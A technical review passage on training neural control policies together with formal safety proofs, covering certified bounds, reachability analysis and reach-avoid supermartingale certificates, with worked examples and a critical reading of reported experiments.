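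The paradox has exceptions. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that tighter methods did better when each pixel could change only slightly, or when the limit applied to the overall size of the change (its Euclidean length). They also found that, on most tasks, networks trained with certified bounds made more mistakes, both on ordinary images and under attack, than networks trained on examples of attacks without any proof. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the difference reached 25 percentage points for ordinary images and 15 under attack. A policy trained to raise its bound might also perform worse in practice.

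### Smoothing the objective

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, reduce both problems by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights:

$$
\mathcal{L}_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).
$$

Averaging turns a jump into a slope and flattens small dips. The effect depends on the size of $\sigma$. In one test, a local minimum remained at $\sigma=10^{-6}$ and disappeared at $5\times10^{-5}$, but at $5\times10^{-4}$ the loss was almost flat and could not guide training.

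Two methods estimate the smoothed gradient. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) compares the loss at pairs of points $\theta+\varepsilon$ and $\theta-\varepsilon$, and needs no gradients. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits certified for pixel changes of up to 0.1. DeepPoly is mathematically the same method as CROWN.

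| Training | Interval bounds | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| PGPE | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| RGS | 90.5 | 91.9 |

With smoothing, the tighter method gives better results. But for pixel changes of up to 0.3, interval bounds with the ordinary gradient still scored higher, at 77.2% against 74.3% for DeepPoly with PGPE. Which method does better also depends on network size. On colour photographs with small pixel changes and ordinary gradients, interval bounds led by one percentage point on a small network, but DeepPoly led by almost eight points on a larger one, even without smoothing. Balauca and colleagues explain that errors in the bounds can grow exponentially with depth, so tightness matters more in deeper networks.

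### Does the paradox apply to control?

Nobody seems to have trained the same control policy with both loose and tight bounds and compared the results. Wicker and colleagues use interval bounds, while most of the later control papers use CROWN or a related method, but the papers differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

Tight bounds probably matter more in control. A method that follows the robot for 20 steps applies the networks 20 times, much like a very deep network. If each step makes the box 10% wider than necessary, the final box is 6.7 times too wide, and at 30% it is 190 times too wide. Marzari and colleagues also note that bounds of this kind become more conservative over longer horizons. The cell size also takes the place of the pixel change, and an engineer can make cells smaller, which moves the problem towards the cases where tight methods train well. The stepwise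 scheme of Wicker and colleagues gains less from tightness because it passes each box through the network only once before returning to the grid.

Smoothing could help with the zero slopes in Algorithm 1, but probably only in its slower form, PGPE. For the cart, random changes with $\sigma=0.05$ bring the force into the successful range 9% of the time at $\theta=0.6$ and 37% of the time at $\theta=0.65$. The smoothed bound therefore rises as $\theta$ approaches the jump, and PGPE can detect this by comparing values. RGS would average gradients that are all zero. Far from the jump, such as at $\theta=0.3$, even PGPE would detect no change. These figures come from a toy example, and Balauca and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

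### Verification inside the training loop

Several groups compute bounds at every training update, or between short rounds of training, so that the policy becomes easier to verify as it learns. Most of them work forwards in time, starting with a box of possible initial states, computing a box that contains every possible next state, and repeating this step until the end of the run. If no box touches an obstacle, no run from the initial box can crash.

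*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains policies on these boxes alone, without any reward from the environment. The loss has terms for the distance from each box's centre to the goal, for overlap with the goal and the obstacles, and for the volume of the boxes. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. With a linear policy, every simulated run avoided the obstacles, but the boxes touched one, so they did not prove the policy safe. With a neural network of three hidden layers, the boxes stayed clear of both obstacles for all 24 steps. As in the loss of Wicker and colleagues, there seems to be a misprint, because the weights listed for this test reward overlap with obstacles and penalise overlap with the goal.

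Training with the volume term can improve a proof without changing the behaviour much. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies, one with a weight of 4 on volume and one with 0.05. The two policies' simulated runs were almost identical, but the first had much tighter boxes. A further term favours policies whose boxes stop moving near the goal. In one run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle can never leave the earlier box once inside it. The method also kept a simulated drone with six state variables clear of two obstacles for 20 steps. On a standard oscillator problem, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 for an earlier method that estimates gradients by repeated trials.

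Long runs are harder because an untrained policy can produce boxes so large that they touch every obstacle. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore verify one step first, then two, and so on up to a target of $K$ steps. They keep a list of regions that came close to an obstacle at earlier steps and continue to train on them, so that training for step 30 doesn't undo the proof for step 10.

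Their loss adds a penalty for unsafe boxes to an ordinary safe reinforcement learning loss. In one dimension, if the obstacle runs from $a$ to $b$ and the box from $l$ to $u$, the penalty is

$$
\max(u-a,0)\cdot\max(b-l,0).
$$

For an obstacle from 2 to 3 and a box from 1.8 to 2.2, the penalty is $0.2\times1.2=0.24$. Moving the box left by 0.1 lowers it to 0.13, and moving it by 0.2 lowers it to 0. Unlike a yes-or-no test, the penalty has a useful slope whenever the proof fails. Wu and colleagues also rescale the penalty during training so that it remains a fixed fraction of the reinforcement learning loss, up to a maximum weight. Without this rescaling, the last small overlaps might have too little effect on training.

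One approach can use different networks for different starting states. If a policy is provably safe from some initial regions, the method saves it for those regions and trains another for the rest. A single small network may have to compromise between starting points, which this approach avoids. On five driving and drone problems, it verified safety over horizons up to ten times as long as the best earlier methods could. The proof covers only the avoidance of unsafe states. The reward encourages the robot to reach the goal, but nothing guarantees that it will.

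A failed proof can also provide a gradient without any boxes. *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) searches for a barrier function, a function of the state that meets a set of conditions which together prove that the system never enters the unsafe set. If no function in the class searched meets the conditions, the method finds the smallest amount $c$ by which they must be relaxed. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda c^2$, plus a term for fitting the unknown parameters of the dynamics. If the conditions fail by 0.3 under one policy and by 0.2 under a similar one, the penalty pushes training towards the second. When $c$ reaches 0, the proof is complete. Wang and colleagues found certificates in most of their tests, for the dynamics they had identified from data.

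The most recent of these papers, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), uses the size of the reachable sets to train the dynamics model as well as the policy. Training became unstable over long horizons and with large initial sets, so this paper also makes the task harder in stages. Training the model this way adds the risk that it becomes easier to verify by becoming less accurate. The proof would then describe a system that behaves differently from the real one.

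### From yes or no to a probability

The methods of Chaudhury, Wu, Wang and their colleagues all assume deterministic dynamics, in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state. They therefore give a yes-or-no guarantee for a whole set of starting states. To handle Gaussian noise, they would need a cutoff like the one in Algorithm 1.

The cutoff would turn a yes-or-no guarantee into a probability. Suppose the dynamics are known apart from independent Gaussian noise, and a forward method proves that every run succeeds as long as the noise stays inside its box. Then, for $N$ steps and $n$ coordinates,

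$$
P(\pi)\ge\eta^{\,nN}.
$$

For four coordinates and 20 steps, $\eta=0.9999$ gives 0.992, with a box about 50% wider in each coordinate than at $\eta=0.99$. The wider box makes the proof harder because the extra width enters at every step. For a Bayesian neural network, the boxes would also have to cover most of the posterior, which may make them too wide to prove anything.

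## Can a policy and its proof be learned together?

A noise cutoff leaves out some probability at every step, so a bound that relies on one falls towards 0 as runs get longer. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* by replacing the step-by-step calculation with a single function of the state, which proves a lower bound for runs of any length. They train this function and the policy together, as two neural networks.

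### Four conditions

They call the function a *reach-avoid supermartingale* (RASM). It gives every state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which is typically low near the goal and high near obstacles. To prove a success probability of at least $p$, where $p<1$, $V$ must be continuous and meet four conditions:

1. $V(x)\ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x)\le 1$ in every initial state.
3. $V(x)\ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ in every unsafe state.
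4. There is a number $\varepsilon>0$ such that, in every state outside the goal where $V(x)<\frac{1}{1-p}$, the expected value at the next state $x'$ is lower by at least $\varepsilon$:

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\mid x,\ \text{action } \pi(x)\big]\le V(x)-\varepsilon .
$$

For $p=0.9$, the value has to rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before the robot can hit anything, although each step lowers it on average. Of these conditions, only the average decrease involves the policy.

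The fast policy from the three-state chain has a simple RASM $V$, which is 0 in the goal, 1 on the approach and 6 in the obstacle. From the approach, the average next value is $0.6\times0+0.3\times1+0.1\times6=0.9$, so the fourth condition holds with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Setting $\frac{1}{1-p}=6$ gives $p\approx0.833$. Raising the obstacle's value to 6.9 still leaves a decrease of 0.01 and proves a success probability of at least 0.855, but at 7 the decrease disappears. With unlimited time, the policy's true probability of success is $0.6/0.7\approx0.857$, so in this example a RASM can prove a bound as close to the true probability as one likes. For the cautious policy, the obstacle's value can be anything below 16, so a RASM can prove any probability below the true value of 0.9375.

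### Why the conditions prove the bound

A *supermartingale* is a sequence of random numbers whose expected next value is never higher than the current one. A casino gambler's money is an example. If the gambler starts with £1 and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding £10 is at most one in ten, because otherwise gamblers would make money on average. The proof for a RASM applies the same reasoning to $V$.

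Let $\lambda=\frac{1}{1-p}$, and follow $V$ along a run. Freeze the value at 0 if the robot reaches the goal, or at $\lambda$ if $V$ reaches $\lambda$ first. Call the resulting sequence $Y_0,Y_1,Y_2,\dots$ Freezing never raises a value, so $Y$ is still a supermartingale. After any number $N$ of steps,

$$
1\;\ge\;V(x_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[Y_N]\;\ge\;\lambda\cdot P(Y\text{ has reached }\lambda\text{ by step }N).
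$$

The second inequality holds because the expected value never rises. The third holds because $Y$ is never negative and stays at $\lambda$ once it gets there. The probability of ever reaching $\lambda$ is therefore at most $1/\lambda=1-p$, a result known as the maximal inequality. Since $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, the same bound applies to the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal.

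The robot must also reach the goal instead of wandering forever, which is why $\varepsilon$ must be positive. If it were 0, a robot that stood still could pass the test. Until the value freezes, its expectation falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at each step. The value starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so the average number of steps before it freezes is at most $1/\varepsilon$. With probability 1, a run therefore ends either in the goal or at level $\lambda$, and the probability that it ends in the goal is at least $p$.

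The same argument gives each starting state its own bound, $1-V(x_0)(1-p)$. With $p=0.9$, a state where $V$ is 0.5 has a bound of 0.95. The argument also gives a rough guarantee for deadlines. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, runs end after 100 steps on average, so at most 1% take more than 10,000 steps. The probability of success within 10,000 steps is therefore at least $p-0.01$. Finite-horizon dynamic programming handles short deadlines much better, because it counts the remaining steps.

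The proof requires the system's equation of motion and the probability distribution of the noise. The state must stay within a closed and bounded region, and the computer check described below also needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Unlike a Bayesian neural network, this setup cannot represent uncertainty about the equation itself. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies the related problem of monitoring certificates while a system runs.

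### The learner–verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues search for the two networks with a *learner*, which trains them, and a *verifier*, which checks the result:

1. Train the policy by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states.
2. Train the certificate and the policy on a loss that measures how badly they violate the conditions.
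3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If they hold, stop and return the policy with its proof. Otherwise, add the states where the check failed to the training data, refine the grid and go back to step 2.

The certificate's output function keeps $V$ from being negative, so the loss needs terms only for the other three conditions. Suppose $V$ is 3 in some state and averages 3.2 over a sample of next states. Training can fix this violation by changing $V$, or by changing the action so that the robot moves to states where $V$ is already lower. The certificate therefore guides the policy's training, as the distances to good and bad cells did in Wicker and colleagues' neural scheme. Unlike those straight-line distances, $V$ can be trained to decrease along a route around an obstacle.

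The verifier can test only finitely many states, so it demands a margin that covers the states in between. Let $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_V$ be Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. Moving a state by a distance $\tau$ changes $V$ there by at most $L_V\tau$. It also changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and the value at the next state by at most $L_V$ times as much. At every grid point, the verifier therefore requires

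$$
\mathbb{E}[V(x')]<V(x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).
$$

With $L_f=1.2$, $L_\pi=2$ and $L_V=5$, $K$ is 23. If the value falls by 0.1 on average at every grid point, $\tau$ must be below 0.0043, and covering a square of side 3 takes about 480,000 points. Žikelić and colleagues add a penalty for large Lipschitz constants to the loss so that a coarser grid is enough. This penalty favours smooth policies, which are easier to check but not necessarily safer.

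To bound the expected next value, the verifier divides the range of the noise into small pieces, uses interval bound propagation to find an upper bound on $V$ for each piece, and weights that bound by the piece's probability. This covers all the noise, so there is no ceiling like the one in Wicker and colleagues' method. The learner needs only rough averages over sampled noise.

The number $p$ appears in the conditions, so an engineer has to choose it before training. The loop then searches for a policy and a proof for that threshold, but does not optimise for a higher one. To maximise the bound, Žikelić and colleagues ran the loop with several thresholds and reported the highest one for which it succeeded.

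### What joint training achieved

The experiments covered a linear system with two state variables, an inverted pendulum, and a robot that has to avoid two obstacles. After 100 rounds of pretraining, the loop verified success probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. A simpler method first proves that the system reaches the goal with probability 1, ignoring obstacles, then derives a safety bound from the same certificate. This method gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third, which suggests that it helps to train for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles at the same time.

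These percentages hold for the worst initial state, so they can't be compared with Wicker and colleagues' averages over all cells. The initial sets are also small and close to the goal. In the linear system, they border the goal, while the unsafe states are more than 1.1 units away and the noise shifts each coordinate by at most 0.01. Under the published equations, a constant push of 0.2 towards the centre takes every initial state into the goal in one step, whatever the noise. The best policy therefore succeeds with certainty, so the shortfall of 6.7 percentage points from 100% comes from the training and the proof method.

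In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues pretrained the policies for only 20 rounds. They then ran the loop once with the policy frozen, so that only the certificate could change. They ran it again with both networks trainable.

| Task | 100 rounds, both trainable | 20 rounds, policy frozen | 20 rounds, both trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |
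| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |

With the policy frozen, the loop ran for seven to ten iterations on each task without finding a proof. With both networks trainable, it found one after four iterations on the linear system and after three on collision avoidance. This is good evidence that changing the policy can make a proof possible where searching for a certificate alone fails. The pendulum result suggests that the method still needs a reasonable starting policy.

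The experiment does not show how much safer the repaired policies were. Žikelić and colleagues call the initial policies unsafe, but a failed search for a proof can't establish that, and they report no simulated success rates from before and after the repair. A frozen policy might have been safe but varied too sharply between nearby states to pass the Lipschitz check. Freezing the policies with 100 rounds of pretraining as well would have helped separate the effect of a poor policy from that of a frozen one. The linear system got a higher bound after 20 rounds than after 100, so chance or the choice of thresholds may account for differences of a few points.

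### Taking the logarithm

High thresholds are difficult because they require a very steep certificate. Between the initial and unsafe states, $V$ has to rise from at most 1 to at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$. If the shortest distance between the two sets is $d$, then

$$
L_V\ge\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{1-p}-1\right).
$$

For $p=0.9999$ and $d=1$, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 9,999, so the grid has to be extremely fine. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$, which is about 9.2 here.

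The logarithm makes the function flatter without weakening the proof. If $W$ is the new certificate, the decrease condition becomes

$$
\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{W(x')}\big]\le W(x)-\varepsilon,
$$

so $e^W$ meets the original conditions and the same theorem applies. An ordinary average of $W$ would not be enough, because it gives too little weight to rare disasters. Suppose $W$ is 5 now, and the next value is 4 with probability 0.99 and 9.21, the unsafe level, with probability 0.01. The average next value is 4.05, which looks like a clear decrease. But the left side of the condition is 5.04, so the check correctly fails.

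The logarithmic check is more lenient because its safety margin is a percentage of the value instead of a fixed amount. Suppose $p=0.9999$, $W=5$, $\tau=0.001$ and $K=20$, where $K$ now uses the Lipschitz constant of $W$. The original value is $e^5\approx148$. A check based on the Lipschitz constant of $e^W$ would require this value to fall by 200, which is impossible because it can't be negative. The logarithmic check requires a fall of only about 2%. Badings and colleagues calculate that the older check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each direction to be equally lenient, or over 3,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

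They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. The usual method multiplies together the largest effect each layer can have, as if the worst cases always coincided. The new method gives less weight to hidden units that have little influence on the output, and uses the fact that the ReLU, a common activation function, is the average of the identity and the absolute value. For a small example network, the usual method gives 10 and the new one gives 4, the exact value.

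The next table shows the highest threshold that each version could verify. A threshold counts as verified if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes.

| Task | Original RASM | Tighter constants only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | None | None | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
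| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, but the harder layout needs both improvements. With both, proving a bound of 99.9999% took between 42 and 175 seconds on average, and on the first task it took no longer than proving a bound of 80%. The low bounds of 2022 were therefore mostly due to limitations in the certificates, not the policies.

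Adding state variables still makes verification harder. Badings and colleagues verified 99.9999% on one task with three state variables and 99.99% on another. With four, they verified 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

In a further test, they started from policies trained by four other reinforcement learning algorithms. Most of these runs also led to proofs of 99.9999%, but no single set of training settings worked reliably for every task. Longer pretraining tended to slow the proof slightly, perhaps because policies trained hard for reward become less smooth. Despite the word "verification" in the paper's title, the loop also changes the policy, so the proof applies to the adjusted version, not the one the user supplied.

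### Joining several proofs

A policy for a long task may be too hard to verify all at once. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, divide the task into shorter reach-avoid tasks. In their test, a robot must cross a floor with nine rooms without touching a wall. The original method found no proof for the whole route, so they trained a separate policy and certificate for each move between rooms. They used binary search to find the highest $p$ that the loop could verify.

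The probabilities multiply along a route, because each policy's guarantee holds from everywhere in the region where the previous one ends. The best route had three parts, and its bound was about

$$
0.723\times0.615\times0.745\approx0.33.
$$

None of the simulated runs shown for this route touched a wall, so the true probability of success is probably much higher than the certified bound. Even with better certificates, the combined bound falls quickly, since three parts certified at 90% each give only 73%.

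To reduce these losses, Žikelić and colleagues proved a tighter bound for the same certificates. Suppose that each step multiplies the expected value of $V$ by at most $\gamma<1$, and that the robot cannot reach an unsafe state in fewer than $N$ steps. Then $V(x_k)/\gamma^k$ is also a supermartingale, and it has to climb to at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$ before a collision. The maximal inequality now limits the probability of failure to

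$$
\frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}
$$

instead of $1/\lambda$.

They calculate $N$ from the step size and the certificate's Lipschitz constant. In their example, $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=100$, $L_V=5$ and no step is longer than 0.1. This gives $N=198$ and lowers the limit on failure from 1% to about 0.14%. However, a certificate with a Lipschitz constant of 5 can only rise from 1 to 100 if the nearest wall is at least 19.8 units from the start, and the whole floor measures 3 by 3. The gain in these rooms must therefore be much smaller. If a wall is 0.5 from the start, $N$ is at most 5 and the limit on failure falls by only about 5% of its value.

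### Continuous time

The certificates so far check the robot only at separate time steps and can miss a collision between two of them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, close this loophole for systems described by stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts at every instant. They replace the expected change over one step by the expected rate of change. For a single state variable with drift $f$ and noise strength $g$, this rate is

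$$
\mathcal{G}V(x)=f(x)\,V'(x)+\tfrac12\,g(x)^2\,V''(x).
$$

The second term accounts for noise, which raises the average of a function that curves upwards. If $V$ is at most $\alpha$ in the initial states and at least $\beta$ in the unsafe states, and $\mathcal{G}V$ is below a fixed negative number everywhere in between, then the probability of success is at least $1-\alpha/\beta$.

The choice of function $V$ affects both the bound and whether the proof works at all. Suppose the drift is $-x$ and the noise strength is 0.2. The robot starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the goal runs from −0.25 to 0.25, and states at or beyond ±1 are unsafe. With $V=x^2$, the rate is $-2x^2+0.04$, which is negative everywhere outside the goal, and the bound is $1-0.25=0.75$. With $V=x^4$, the rate is still negative outside the goal and the bound rises to 0.94. With $V=x^8$, the rate is positive just outside the goal,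 so the proof fails. A neural network can learn a shape that is flat enough near the goal and steep enough near the obstacles.

Neustroev and colleagues also add conditions that prove the system will probably stay in the goal after reaching it, which is useful for a robot that has to stop at its destination. They tested two systems with two state variables each, using policies chosen in advance, and left joint training for later work.

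*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) trains a continuous-time policy and its certificate together, without a separate verifier. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell. The loss is a weighted sum of these violations, so a loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate is valid. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges others to limit the total number of cells. The method worked with up to five state variables.

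For larger systems, Kong and colleagues train the certificate's last layer on randomly sampled states, a method that handled at least ten variables. The resulting guarantee is weaker because the conditions hold, with high confidence, everywhere except in a small region whose location is unknown. Most runs could still pass through that region, so this is not yet a certified lower bound on the probability of success.

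### Maximising the bound directly

Polynomial certificates make it possible to optimise the bound itself instead of trying one threshold after another. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a separate polynomial for each number of remaining steps. Each one approximates the exact value function from the backward recursion, with some slack because a polynomial cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of the goal. If the polynomial for the full $H$ steps is at least $r$ in every initial state, the lower bound is

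$$
r-\alpha_H-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\beta_i,
$$

where $\alpha_H$ is the slack allowed in the goal and the unsafe set, and $\beta_i$ is the extra slack at step $i$. With $r=0.99$, $\alpha_H=0.02$ and $\beta_i=0.003$ at each of 20 steps, the bound is 0.91.

To ensure that the conditions hold everywhere, Mazouz and colleagues write the relevant polynomials as sums of squares, which can never be negative. For example, $x^2-2x+2$ equals $(x-1)^2+1$. They use standard solvers, which can search for such polynomials efficiently, to find the controller and the certificate together. They show that the RASM is a special case of their certificates and argue that using one function for all time steps forces the neural method to use large networks, which are hard to verify. Their method requires polynomial dynamics or a polynomial approximation with guaranteed error limits.

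In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues extend polynomial certificates to requirements on infinite runs, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station.

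## Are the synthesised policies safer, or only easier to prove safe?

A certified bound can rise because the policy succeeds more often, because its behaviour is easier to bound, or both. By the definition of the gap,

$$
\text{change in } L=\text{change in } P-\text{change in gap}.
$$

Wicker and colleagues' experiments produced both safer policies and policies that were easier to prove safe. In four of their six main comparisons, the synthesised policy succeeded more often in simulation than the original. In the other two, the original policy already succeeded in every simulated run, so only the certified bound could show an improvement.

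### Three obstacle layouts

The larger experiment, from the 2023 paper, uses the point-mass robot in three layouts. Layout v1 has one obstacle between the start and the goal, v2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag makes the robot steer around five interleaving triangles. For each layout, Wicker and colleagues first trained a policy on their usual distance-based reward. They then kept the dynamics model fixed and used Algorithm 2 to synthesise a new policy, with 100 candidate actions per cell and a limit of 50 time steps.

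They estimated success rates from 500 simulated runs and averaged the certified bound over all cells. The last column shows the average bound among only the cells with a bound above 0, calculated by dividing the overall average by the share of such cells.

| Layout and policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Cells with a bound above 0 | Average bound in those cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, reward-trained | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% | 0.33 |
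| v1, synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% | 0.98 |
| v2, reward-trained | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% | 0.40 |
| v2, synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% | 0.96 |
| Zigzag, reward-trained | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% | 0.98 |
| Zigzag, synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% | 0.78 |

The synthesised policies failed about 70% less often in v1 and v2, and not at all in Zigzag. With 500 runs per policy, the standard error of each difference is about two percentage points, so gains of 13 to 19 points are far too large to be chance variation between simulated runs. When Wicker and colleagues repeated the v1 experiment with a different approximation to the posterior, the success rate and the bound both rose again.

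It is less clear whether the robot became safer in the everyday sense, because the success rate counts both collisions and late arrivals as failures. If most of the original failures were timeouts, the new policies are mainly faster or better at navigating.

The paper is also unclear about which system the simulated runs used. In the text, Wicker and colleagues say they simulated the learned model, but a figure caption places the synthesised policy's runs in the real environment, meaning the robot's true equations of motion. Success in the learned model would show only that the policy works in the model used to synthesise it. A successful test under the true equations would be much better evidence, because the synthesis never used them directly.

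The number of runs is also slightly uncertain. A success rate of 78.9% would mean 394.5 successes out of 500, and the rates for the other two reward-trained policies also give counts ending in .5. Averaging over two batches of 500 runs would explain all three rates.

### Why the difference is not the gap

For the synthesised policy in v1, the success rate of 0.94 and the average bound of 0.789 cover different states, so their difference of 0.15 doesn't measure the gap between the policy's success probability and its bound. The success rate describes the runs' starting states, while the average bound covers every cell, including places and speeds that the robot may never encounter. Suppose 80% of cells have a bound of 0.98, the rest have a bound of 0, and the robot starts in a cell with the higher bound and succeeds with probability 0.99. The average bound is then 0.784, about 0.2 below the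 success rate, but the gap at the start is only 0.01.

In v1, cells with a bound above 0 have an average bound of 0.98, which is higher than the simulated success rate of 0.94. If the true success probability were 0.98, 500 runs would almost never give a rate as low as 0.94. So if the runs used the learned model, either the bounds at their starting states are lower than in a typical certified cell, or some of the reported bounds are too high. The bound at the starting state would show which explanation is right, and it is also the number an operator would need, but Wicker and colleagues do not report it.

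### How much did the bound rise?

In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues state that synthesis made the certified probabilities "eight to nine times higher" in a challenging navigation task. The claim remains in the final version, published in 2024, but the results do not support it. Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of 3.7 in v1, 3.1 in v2 and 3.8 in Zigzag. The abstract more accurately reports that, in the hardest layout, synthesis more than tripled the average bound and more than quadrupled the number of certified cells.

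The improvement differed in form between layouts. In v1, the share of certified cells grew by only about a quarter, and most of the gain came from cells that already had a bound. Assuming none of those cells lost its bound, they would have to average about 0.97 after synthesis, up from 0.33, even if every newly certified cell had a bound of 1.

In Zigzag, the gain came from certifying cells that previously had no guarantee. The reward-trained policy had an average bound of 0.98 in a fifth of the cells and 0 everywhere else. Some of that fifth may be goal cells, which have a bound of 1 under any policy. The synthesised policy's average was lower, at 0.78, but its guarantees did not necessarily get worse. If the original cells kept their bounds, the newly certified ones average about 0.73.

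### Tests close to the goal

The 2021 experiments better distinguish safer policies from those that are only easier to prove safe, because Wicker and colleagues averaged the bound only over the cells where the simulated runs started. Subtracting that average from the success rate therefore gives a rough estimate of the average gap. All the runs used the learned model and started near the goal.

| | Success before | Success after | Bound before | Bound after | Estimated gap before | Estimated gap after |
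|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-mass robot | 73.8% | 98.6% | 0.444 | 0.960 | 0.294 | 0.027 |
| Car in Zigzag | 100% | 100% | 0.786 | 0.855 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Hovercraft | 100% | 100% | 0.668 | 0.971 | 0.332 | 0.029 |

For the point-mass robot, the bound rose by 0.515. About 0.248 of this came from a higher success rate and 0.267 from a smaller gap between the success rate and the bound, so roughly half the gain was in behaviour and half in provability. For the car and the hovercraft, the whole measured gain was in provability.

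Each estimate used 100 simulated runs, which is enough to confirm the point-mass robot's improvement. A success rate of 74 in 100 is compatible with true probabilities from about 0.64 to 0.82, and 99 in 100 with about 0.95 to 1, so the two ranges are well apart. (The published percentages are not whole numbers of runs, so they may be averages over several such estimates.)

If a policy succeeds in all 100 runs, we can be 95% confident only that it succeeds at least 97% of the time. The car and the hovercraft may therefore have become slightly safer or less safe, but a change of more than about three percentage points is unlikely.

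The hovercraft's certified bound after synthesis, 0.971, is almost the same as this statistical bound. For the car, 100 simulated runs give a stronger lower bound (0.97) than the certificate does (0.855).

The point-mass task had no obstacles, so the robot's improvement was not in avoiding collisions. The only unsafe states were those in which the robot moved too fast, and the paper's appendix lists the requirement simply as reaching the goal. The original policy pushed too weakly in one direction, and synthesis corrected this. But the synthesised policy had also received more training than the original, on the reward as well as the bound, so a few more rounds of ordinary training might have fixed the weak push too.

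### Is a gain in provability worth having?

The clearest example of training making a policy only easier to prove safe is the pair of policies from Chaudhury and colleagues that behaved almost identically but had boxes of very different sizes. The researchers note that a method that uses more computation, such as one that splits the set of starting states into smaller pieces, could give similarly tight bounds for the policy with the larger boxes. Training for tightness thus saved computation in the proof, which could be valuable if a robot has to recheck its plan during operation because an obstacle has moved.

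A policy that is easy to certify can also save development time. According to Kong and colleagues, engineers often have to retrain a neural network controller and try to certify it again without clear guidance on what to change. Including the bound in training provides that guidance.

A stronger guarantee also matters to an operator who has to prove a minimum success rate, but it does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

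### Limits of the baseline

The gains in simulated success in the three obstacle layouts are large, but they may have little to do with certified bounds. The synthesised policy differs from the reward-trained one in at least three ways:

- Its objective is the reach-avoid specification itself, not a discounted reward.
- Its table is more detailed. The original table divides each velocity into five intervals, or three in Zigzag, while the synthesis grid has seven or eight. The synthesised policy can also use a different action at each time step, whereas the original apparently uses the same one throughout.
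- It scores each action by the worst cell that the robot might reach under each sampled network.

Only the worst-case scoring is specific to certification. Ordinary dynamic programming could maximise an estimate of the success probability on the same fine grid, without worst-case reasoning, and might do as well or better in simulation. Wicker and colleagues did not try this. They attribute the higher success rates to the fact that the original reward penalises passing through an obstacle by only a limited amount, while synthesis is meant to enforce safety strictly. That argument for optimising the specification would apply equally to an uncertified method.

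The reward-trained policy may also be a weak baseline. Wicker and colleagues set the weight of the obstacle penalty to 0.25 in v1 and v2, but only 0.125 in Zigzag, the layout with the most obstacles. They do not report how other weights affected the success rate. In the 2021 car experiment, the reward contained no information about obstacles, so the learner had to discover them by trial and error. Neither paper includes a baseline from *safe reinforcement learning*, which trains policies under explicit safety constraints.

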